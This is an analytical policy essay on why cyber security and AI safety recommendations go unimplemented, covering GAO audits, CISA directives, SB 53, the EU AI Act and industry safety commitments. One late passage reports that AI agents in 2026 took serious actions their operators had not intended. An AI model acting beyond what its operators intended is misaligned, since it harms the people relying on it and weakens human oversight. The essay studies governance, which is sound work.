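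Ware's task force does not deserve all the blame for this. Its members asked for standards and certification in general terms, and other people chose the labels and classes. The plan also depended on the government buying the secure products it certified, and it did not buy many. The success of the C2 policy suggests that a similar rule for B2 might have created a market. But given the navy's experiment, it seems at least as likely that people would have looked for ways around the new systems.

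### Telling bad advice from ignored advice

Defenders of panels reply that panels repeat their advice because the problem has not gone away. A doctor may tell a smoker to quit at every visit, and the repetition doesn't make the advice worse. This is a good answer to the complaint that panels are unoriginal, but it doesn't show that their advice works, because people who keep recommending a useless treatment can say the same thing.

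To tell whether ignored advice was good, we have to look at what happened to people who took it. Security specialists recommended stronger logins for years while agencies delayed, and this advice was good. In 2019 Google reported that sending a code to a user's phone had blocked 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones.

Panels have recommended information sharing for just as long, with much less evidence that it works. Tanji had run and belonged to groups that exchange warnings, and he wrote in OODA Loop that he knew of no meaningful measure of what members gained. Sharing may work well, but after more than two decades its supporters should be able to show that it does.

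Comparing organizations that followed a recommendation with those that didn't can be misleading, because careful organizations tend to follow a lot of advice at once. The comparison is more reliable when a rule reaches similar places at different times. American states began requiring companies to tell residents about stolen data in different years, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare states before and after their laws took effect. In 2011 they estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent, a modest benefit but evidence that the advice did some good.

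Advice also has to be adequately tried before its results can count against it. The Pentagon spent about 4 percent of what the Defense Science Board had recommended for organizing its defenses, so any failure there is weak evidence against the board's plan. The Orange Book was tried more thoroughly, with its own center and 15 years of evaluations, so its results are stronger evidence against its approach.

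Whether the government keeps a recommendation is a poor guide to its quality. In 2020 Lewis opposed creating a national cyber director, fearing the director would end up in "a satellite office and struggling for influence". He wanted the State Department bureau immediately and also supported strengthening CISA and the center that combined intelligence on cyber threats. In 2025 the Trump administration weakened or moved to close all three bodies he had supported, while the director's office survived.

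Advice about catastrophes is the hardest to judge because, until one happens, nobody can compare countries that prepared for it with countries that didn't. Officials can still test parts of a plan. They can shut down a system during an exercise and time how long it takes to restore, or check after an accidental failure whether organizations with a recovery plan resumed work sooner.

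## Whether follow-up, money and legal duties change the result

The right remedy depends on why advice goes unimplemented. If agencies neglect advice out of habit, or because the official who accepted it has left, regular follow-up should get more of it implemented. If the people who would have to act gain too little from acting, they can answer every follow-up question and still do nothing until someone pays or compels them. And if the advice is bad, follow-up and mandates may raise the implementation rate without making anyone safer.

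Nobody has run an experiment on whether follow-up, money and legal duties affect whether agencies implement recommendations. But the government has tried several arrangements that differ in how closely someone checks on agencies and what happens to those that do nothing.

### A duty to reply

The mildest arrangement is a duty to respond to recommendations. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress within one year what the administration will do about a presidential panel's public recommendations, or why it will do nothing. A president can reject every recommendation and still comply by giving reasons.

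The GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998) examined whether agencies had sent Congress replies to 17 panel reports from fiscal years 1995 and 1996. Four reports did not need a reply, and agencies had sent nothing about the other 13. At six of the nine responsible agencies, the officer in charge of advisory committees did not know that replies were required.

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, was supposed to make sure agencies wrote the replies. The office responsible had eight employees to oversee 963 committees. It had not contacted any of the nine agencies, because its officials thought the replies were the agencies' job. The GAO had described much the same failure in 1988.

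Self-interest is a poor explanation for zero replies out of 13. An agency that wanted to avoid acting on a report could have refused it in a short letter. The organizational view explains the officers' ignorance much better, since two sets of officials each had part of the task and neither did it.

The GAO recommended that the General Services Administration (GSA) make sure agencies filed their replies. It later marked the recommendation as implemented, partly because the GSA had reissued its guidance on the duty to file. Reissuing the guidance was a sensible response to officers who had never heard of the duty, but it doesn't show that Congress received any replies.

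The duty also covers few of the panels that have advised on cyber security, because it applies only to presidential panels. Of the eight main panels since 1970, only two were presidential, in 1997 and 2016.

Many panels try to find out what happened to their advice. The GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2020) examined 11 committees. Nine made recommendations to agencies, and eight of those tried to track the agencies' responses. But many did not put all of this information online, so outsiders could not easily use it to press an agency. The GAO asked Congress to consider requiring committees to post their public documents. In February 2026, a bill was pending and the request was still open.

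A newer law, the GAO-IG Act, requires agencies to publish the status of their auditors' recommendations, but some have complied halfheartedly. The watchdog group POGO found that the Department of Agriculture's 75-page list didn't detail how the department was carrying out the recommendations it had accepted or why it had rejected the others.

### Auditors who come back

The GAO cannot compel agencies either, but it keeps checking whether they have acted on its recommendations. Its staff review each recommendation at least once a year, the GAO (2009) told Congress. They leave it open if the agency has only made plans or done part of the work. They close it as implemented if the agency has done what they asked, or something that meets "the spirit--rather than the letter" of it. They can also close it as not implemented if the agency has no intention of acting or if circumstances have made the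 advice invalid.

This test is stricter than FDD's, which counts a recommendation as implemented once Congress passes it. It is also stricter than the standard some agencies have applied to themselves. The GAO's *Audit Resolution* found that agencies had closed 18 audit recommendations without enough evidence that anyone had finished the work.

Agencies carry out about three-quarters of the GAO's recommendations within four years. The GAO (2014) credited its reliable data and careful findings for this. The GAO also sends its reports to the committees that oversee agencies and help decide their budgets, which probably matters at least as much.

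Since 2015 the GAO has also written to the heads of selected agencies about the recommendations it considers most important. If agency heads' inattention were the main obstacle, these letters should work well. According to the GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security had 39 of these recommendations open in May 2025. By July 2026 it had implemented five, or 13 percent. The GAO dropped two as no longer valid and added seven, which brought the total back to 39.

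The Office of the Director of National Intelligence started with 14 priority items and implemented one. The GAO removed the priority status of eight others and added one new item, which left six on the list. Anyone who compared only the lengths of the two agencies' lists would think the office had made much more progress than Homeland Security.

These low figures do not show that the letters fail, because the GAO writes them about recommendations that are still open, and those tend to be the harder ones. Suppose an agency receives 80 easy recommendations and 20 hard ones, and each year carries out half of the remaining easy ones and a tenth of the remaining hard ones. In the first year it completes 42 of the 100. After four years it has completed about 82, and most of the 18 left are hard. In the fifth year it completes about four of those 18, or 21 percent, although its rates for easy and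 hard recommendations have not changed. If the auditors had written to the agency's head about those 18 at the start of the fifth year, the letter would seem to have lowered the completion rate.

The same problem affects the Pentagon's figures. FEDweek reported that the Defense Department had implemented 26 percent of 68 priority recommendations, a lower rate than for its other recommendations. To measure the effect of a priority letter, the GAO would have to leave some equally difficult recommendations out of it and compare the two groups.

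Sometimes one agency's progress depends on another. In a letter to Homeland Security, the GAO explained that some agencies had not fully implemented a program for protecting their networks and data because they lacked guidance, which it wanted CISA to supply. Pressuring those agencies would not have produced the guidance, and CISA was short of staff because about 1,000 employees had left (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

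Continuing audits may also favor advice that an auditor can easily check. The GAO's *Information Security* lists 40 recommendations from November 2026 on "zero trust", the practice of verifying every user and device even inside an agency's own network. In several of them, the GAO asks a department to document something, such as who is responsible for what. The Agriculture and Commerce departments received some of these in identical words. Auditors can confirm within minutes that a document exists, but they need much longer to find out whether a department has become harder to break into.

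### Replies to crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its advice. However, under *49 USC 1135*, the secretary of transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. If the department agrees to act, the reply must include a proposed timetable.

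The board then follows each recommendation until it closes the case, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. By 2019 it had made more than 14,900, and it reported that recipients had acted favorably on more than 80 percent on average.

In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*, the rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 percent from 1988 to 2008. Figures this steady are probably running totals that go back to the board's early years. If so, a bad year would barely change them, and we can't use them to tell whether follow-up was getting better or worse.

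Presidents and transportation secretaries have very similar duties to reply, yet the president's duty produced nothing in 13 cases. One likely reason is that the safety board still exists when the secretary's reply is due, and its staff will notice a missing letter and object to a bad one. A presidential panel has often disbanded by the time the president's reply is due, and that reply is supposed to go to Congress, which may have forgotten the panel.

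The high acceptance rate is harder to attribute to the duty. Congress imposed the duty in 1974, but the published rates start in 1988, so they can't be compared with rates from before it existed. Aviation also has several advantages over cyber security. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, so investigators can usually find a specific cause and propose a specific repair. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then require every American airline to make that repair. An airline that ignores a known danger may lose a plane and its customers' trust, so it bears much of the harm itself. And after engineers fix a faulty part, no attacker tries to find a way to make the new one fail.

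Even with those advantages, the board has struggled when its advice would impose costs on many operators. It wanted the FAA to require charter airlines to adopt safety management systems, which are formal programs for finding and reducing hazards. The aviation journalist Pimentel reported that the FAA was instead offering a voluntary program and studying whether a requirement was feasible. Officials had to take a position in reply to the board, but this did not make them agree, and the FAA did not adopt a requirement until 2024, about eight years after the board had asked for one.

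### Commissioners who could file the bill

Nobody had to respond to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations, but some of its commissioners sat in Congress, and its staff wrote many of the recommendations as draft bills. A legislator who liked one could introduce it without having to draft it first.

The commissioners then tried to put these drafts into the annual defense act. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, while most bills never get a vote. A short provision on cyber security can pass as part of a law that funds soldiers' pay, and a president who dislikes the provision can stop it only by vetoing the whole act.

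The Cyberspace Solarium Commission reported that the defense act for fiscal year 2021, besides creating the national cyber director, set out the duties of the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector, required a plan for restarting the economy after a disaster, created a joint office for planning cyber defense, and ordered a review of the military's cyber forces. The commissioners kept revising the proposals that had failed, to have them "ready when the time comes". One was for a State Department bureau, which the Senate had not passed by August 2021 but Congress included in the defense act of December 2022.

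The same method failed when a proposal would have put new duties on powerful companies. The commissioners wanted the government to identify "systemically important critical infrastructure", meaning systems whose failure would harm the whole country. The companies that run them would have had to meet security requirements in return for government help and some legal protection. In 2022 the House included a version in its defense bill, but banks and other industries opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final act. The commission's proposed national law on data security and privacy also stalled.

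This is the best evidence here for the economic explanation. The same commission proposed both the director's office and the infrastructure measure, and its members tried to pass both through the same annual act. Congress accepted only the director's office, which cost companies little. But the two proposals came up in different years, and the infrastructure proposal was harder to write because someone had to decide which companies belonged on the list.

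### Orders that agencies must obey

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies have a legal duty to follow. It cannot fine an agency that disobeys or take money from the agency's budget.

Directives to fix known flaws seem to have worked fairly well. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to repair critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days. By the department's account, the average repair time fell from about five months to about three weeks. A 2021 directive covered flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek noted that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline. In 2024 the security company Bitsight found that federal agencies were over 50 percent more likely than other organizations to repair these flaws on time. Agencies may have been better at this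 before the 2021 directive too, so it may not explain the whole difference.

The deadlines can now be very short. On a Tuesday in October, CISA ordered federal agencies to address dangerous flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, by that Thursday (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

In June 2026, CISA (2026) also changed its repair priorities, telling agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. ExecutiveGov reported that the new directive replaced the 2021 directive and a 2019 order. Agencies now judge urgency by whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. An agency that fully followed the old orders may therefore have spent time on repairs that could have waited.

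A directive on cloud services went much worse. In December 2024 CISA ordered agencies to adopt a set of secure settings by June 2025. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and 78 still did not comply in February 2026. The inspector general wrote that compliance "had not improved", although ten more agencies had complied since the deadline. He blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives.

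That can't be the whole explanation, because CISA had no more power over the agencies that repaired their flaws. The two results also measure different things. An agency failed the cloud test if it missed a single mandatory setting. If a directive required 50 settings and each agency had an independent 97 percent chance of adopting each one, about 22 percent of agencies would adopt all 50, which is close to the 24 percent that complied in February.

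This does not excuse the agencies, because the missing settings included stronger logins and a block on outdated ways of logging in, which matter far more than most settings. But we can't tell from the share of agencies with a perfect score whether the typical agency had ignored the directive or nearly finished carrying it out.

Congress exempted intelligence agencies from these directives because it expected them to do even better without them. According to Pub K Group's *CIA Report Prompts Call for DHS Cyber Authority Over Intelligence Agencies*, Senator Ron Wyden called the exemption a mistake after learning that intelligence agencies had not adopted stronger logins. Civilian agencies were also years late in adopting them, so this is better evidence that intelligence agencies needed pressure than that a directive would have provided enough of it.

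### Easier requests and stronger agencies

Most of these comparisons have an obvious alternative explanation.

| Comparison | What it seems to show | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| GAO recommendations and panel recommendations | Repeated checks get advice implemented | The GAO usually asks one agency for a smaller and more feasible change |
| Priority and other GAO recommendations | Letters to the top achieve little | Priority items are often the hard ones that remain |
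| The safety board and presidential panels | Officials answer a permanent body | Transport has strong regulators, and one figure counts accepted advice while the other counts replies |
| Flaw repairs and cloud settings | Orders work for some tasks only | A flaw is one repair, while the cloud test required every setting |
| The cyber director and duties for infrastructure companies | Companies can block costs | The proposals came up in different years, and one was harder to write |

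The first comparison is probably the most misleading. Even if panels hired auditors to follow up their advice every year, they would still be asking agencies to give up money and authority. The GAO follows up its advice on national strategy and on technical repairs in the same way, but it has much less success with national strategy.

Follow-up therefore seems to help most when an agency has no strong objection but has forgotten the task or never assigned it. It helps less when the agency would lose something by complying. A legal duty can get agencies to complete a clear, urgent task, such as a software repair, even without penalties. The absence of penalties may matter more when an agency has to configure a long list of settings.

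Money is the hardest to test separately, because these arrangements differ mainly in who checks and what the law requires. The Pentagon's extra spending on low-cost protective measures after 1996 still earned only a yellow rating, which suggests that money alone is not enough. Cuts are clearer evidence that it is necessary. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator who leads a group of companies that exchange warnings, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that CISA was sending fewer alerts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had also stopped adding context to many newly reported flaws. He blamed both on lower "staffing and dollars".

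This evidence doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. The secure cloud settings would probably have reduced break-ins, but the inspector general's figures measure only compliance. An equally strict directive to adopt a useless product could have produced the same percentages.

### What a memo or a deadline can end

The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to investigate computer attacks the way the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) called it "loosely modeled" on the NTSB. Unlike the NTSB, it was not established by statute and could not force companies to hand over evidence. Its members also had other jobs, and several worked for technology companies with an interest in its subject.

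The Cyber Safety Review Board could still be effective. In 2024 it published a scathing report on Microsoft after Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email through the company's cloud service. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report and was acting on all the recommendations that applied to it. No law required that reply, but Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government, so it had good commercial reasons to look cooperative.

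On January 20, 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board and the department's other advisory committees. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quoted the dismissal memo's stated aim of "eliminating the misuse of resources". According to SecureWorld, the board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to restore the board, MeriTalk reported.

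Greene thought the board was vital but that the administration could improve its original design. Since then, legislators have proposed replacements. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a September proposal by Senator Ed Markey. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two months later, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a board for cyber and AI incidents. Creating the board by law would make it harder for one official to close it with a memo, although a president could still leave its seats empty.

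The 2015 information sharing law shows that a statute can be fragile too. Congress passed it for ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress has since revived it only for short periods, in temporary spending laws. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported two lapses. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the latest extension runs to December 11, 2026.

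This time companies want the law renewed, because it protects them from lawsuits, including antitrust claims. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it includes a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, called Paul "the impediment", according to Roll Call.

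Zegart's point about the many chances to block a law applies to renewals too. An expiry date lets one well-placed senator end a program that most of his colleagues support. Expiry dates have a purpose, since they make Congress reconsider laws that may have failed. In this case, though, the argument has mostly been about something other than whether the law failed.

*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that industry groups now want the law's ten-year renewal included in the annual defense act, the method the Solarium Commission used. Paul will lose his chairmanship in January because Democrats won both houses of Congress.

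The lapses have had little effect on sharing so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". One of the law's main programs had already shrunk while the law was fully in force. The law required Homeland Security to set up a way for companies to send it warnings, and CISA ran an automated system for this. The system's number of users had fallen by 65 percent since 2020, according to HSToday's *OIG*. In September 2025 the department's inspector general advised CISA to decide whether to keep the system (DHS OIG, 2025).

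So Congress could renew the law for ten years and still see little sharing through the government's own system. Companies that already trust one another may keep sharing during a lapse. Daniel thought the uncertainty had mainly discouraged newcomers. On December 5, 2026, a company considering joining could count on only six more days of legal protection.

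## What has happened so far to recommendations on AI safety

AI safety advice is too recent to have gone unimplemented for decades. The first large American commission on AI published its final report in 2021, and most of the safety proposals now before governments came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A few recommendations have already become law, and one large set of federal actions was implemented and then reversed.

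Much of what AI panels recommend has little to do with safety. Governments often want to know how to attract investment or stay ahead of China, and a report on those subjects may include only one chapter on preventing harm. If a government followed the investment advice and ignored that chapter, a single implementation rate for the whole report would make its safety record look much better than it was.

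### Advice to Washington

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, was mostly concerned with competition. In a letter introducing the commission's *Final Report*, its executive director described the mission as maintaining the country's advantage in AI. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* led with the commission's call for billions of dollars of investment. The 15 commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, companies that could expect to gain from some of that spending.

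Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks each of the commission's recommendations. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) reported, citing Wired, that over 190 laws had included the commission's advice in 2021 alone. That figure can't be right, because Congress did not pass that many laws of any kind that year. It may refer to separate provisions or to pending bills.

The Pentagon was not ready to act on some of the commission's recommendations. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the department first had "to build the right foundations," according to Defense Daily. The commission's executive director hoped Groen would take over getting the recommendations implemented. In 2022 the Pentagon merged Groen's center into a new office.

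The commission's advice on nuclear weapons has fared fairly well. The commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize their use, and to seek the same promise from China and Russia. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in these decisions, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in control of them. Russia was not part of that agreement, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check. The agreement also required little change, since neither government had announced any plan to let a computer launch missiles.

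The House of Representatives set up its own task force, which reported in December 2024. Its 24 members could introduce and vote on bills, which most panels cannot. But *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described its advice as focused on the race for leadership in AI innovation. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* reported that the members favored light regulation, with flexible rules for each sector, and did not expect Congress to act soon.

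The task force made 89 recommendations. Its two leaders later combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals in the American Leadership in AI Act, which covers testing standards, research, the government's use of AI, training, and crimes involving deepfakes. When they introduced it, MeriTalk reported that members of Congress had proposed well over 150 AI bills in a few years, but Congress had passed no comprehensive regulation.

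In August 2026, a tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The tracker covers only selected topics, so it may leave out smaller provisions in other laws. The task force deserves little credit for the act, because senators introduced it about six months before the task force reported.

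More specific safety advice came from the National AI Advisory Committee, a standing panel. According to a list kept by NIST, it recommended a system in November 2023 for reporting "adverse events", meaning harm or near misses involving AI. Congress does not appear to have required such reports. A month later the committee made a recommendation about implementing the AI Safety Institute, a government office for testing advanced models that the Commerce Department had already announced. The Trump administration kept the office but removed "safety" from its name in June 2025.

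In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order requiring the developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The following July, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due within 270 days on schedule. Many of these actions were reports and guidelines, which agencies can finish on time without making any AI system safer.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct. A count in July 2024 would have shown that almost all the actions due by then had been implemented, but the revocation six months later removed the legal basis for all of them.

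The administration has since gone back to asking companies to cooperate. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described a new order that lets companies give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyber attacks. Companies may decline, and the government can't block a release.

### What California took from its experts

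California is the clearest case so far of a panel's safety advice becoming law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He asked for advice from a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025, and Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, about 15 weeks later.

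| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Companies tell the public how they manage severe risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Companies report serious incidents to the government | Developers must report them to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Companies may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers |
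| Outsiders evaluate the models, and the law protects independent researchers who do so | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but need not hire any, and independent researchers get no new protection |

The experts probably affected the law. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 before they finished, but that version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing center. He added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents in July 2025, weeks after the final report. He already thought AI companies should face some duties, though, since he had also written the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The experts may have helped more by giving Newsom a version he could sign.

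The legislature weakened the recommendation on outside evaluation. One draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Audits would have cost companies money and let outsiders judge them, while companies can meet most of the law's other requirements with documents they write themselves.

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue.

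A company can also make a violation less likely by promising less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that promised only to consider pausing after failing a certain test could discuss a pause, continue development and still comply. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

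It is too early to know whether the law has made AI safer. The state must start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, which should at least show whether companies are sending any. Courts could weaken the law before then, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### A scientific panel and a delayed law

In 2023 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed an advisory board on governing AI. O'Brien and Miller, of the Associated Press, reported that he welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes scientific research.

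The board's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel on AI, similar to the climate panel, along with regular talks between governments, an exchange for technical standards and a small UN office. Its other three main recommendations, on training, funding and data, were largely meant to help poorer countries benefit from AI. It did not recommend an inspection agency, although it said one might become necessary if the risks grew.

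Within days of the report's publication in September 2024, governments agreed to create the panel and hold the talks. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and approved the panel's 40 members over American objections in February 2026. The panel therefore had members about 17 months after the report recommended it, which is fast for the United Nations.

Governments have implemented a recommendation to create another source of advice, a panel that summarizes evidence but does not cover military uses. The panel does not tell governments what to do, so others will have to decide whether to act on any danger it warns about.

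The European Union's AI Act tries to turn expert advice on AI safety into legal duties. In 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published guidelines that asked for human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires versions of these for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of the high-risk duties were supposed to start on August 2, 2026.

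According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late. This was a fair point, since a company can't easily prove it meets a standard that does not exist yet. But the European Union also missed its own deadline, and people who are turned down for a job or a loan by faulty software will wait at least 16 months longer for protection.

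Europe's rules for the most powerful AI models are separate, so the postponement is weak evidence about them. Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give European officials a framework that meets certain criteria.

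### Scoring the promises of 2023

Companies have also promised governments many of the things that experts recommend. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Biden administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

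In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. For example, they turned a commitment on social risks into four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research. They used only documents that companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

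The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did much better on some promises than others.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
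| Test models for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Companies describe what their models can do because they want customers. All 16 had joined a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it shared any information about risks.

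Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security but not disclosed it, since detailed descriptions of defenses can help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each gave enough information to score 67 percent, so the others could probably have said more. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 percent. The need for secrecy doesn't explain this score well, because companies have to publicize a reward if they want people to claim it.

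Some scores were too generous. The highest average, 92 percent, was for helping people identify sounds and images made by AI. Half the companies made no models that produce sounds or images, and many of those companies got full marks because they had nothing to label. The average was 84 percent among the companies that did make such models. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting some child abuse.

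The 53 percent therefore roughly measures how much companies could show the public they had implemented. It does not measure how much of this they would have done without the commitments. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. They also blame the commitments' vague wording and the lack of any way to monitor whether companies kept them.

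### Twenty signatures and twelve frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks. Each would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025.

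*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by that November, eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework. Publishing a framework is a form of adoption, so the adoption rate was 60 percent about nine months after the deadline.

Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on how industries like aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. If the eight companies without frameworks counted as zeros, the median for all twenty would be between 8 and 18 percent.

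Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had identified yet. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without any way to measure them. Seven earned no credit for using internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a position like a chief risk officer. Some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.

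These are demanding criteria for a new industry. Engineers can estimate the chance that a jet engine will fail, but nobody has decades of data on AI systems escaping human control. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had also helped write the standard it used, and another group might have chosen different criteria or weights.

The most useful result comes from comparing companies with one another, which avoids some of these problems. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The difference was largest for governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies have less excuse for failing to decide who can stop a release and who checks that decision, because doing so does not require a scientific breakthrough.

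The much lower Seoul scores don't show that companies became less careful, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic scored 80 percent in the White House study and 34 percent in the Seoul study. In the White House study, companies got full credit for evidence that they had taken a fairly simple step, while the Seoul study scored how completely a document described a whole system of risk management. The Seoul study also measured only what companies wrote down, so a careful company could score low because its framework was vague, or a careless one could score high with an excellent framework that it ignored.

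### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents carrying out tasks for people took serious actions their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute had all reported cases. In the United States, reports of such failures led to new promises.

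On September 29, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Like the 2023 promises, the accord mentions laws or regulations that might come later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it was only "a start".

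Unlike the 2023 commitments, it soon had an official body to follow it up. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force formally adopted its charter in October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also told AI companies to report incidents. The National AI Advisory Committee had recommended something close to this almost three years earlier, but no law backed the task force's instruction.

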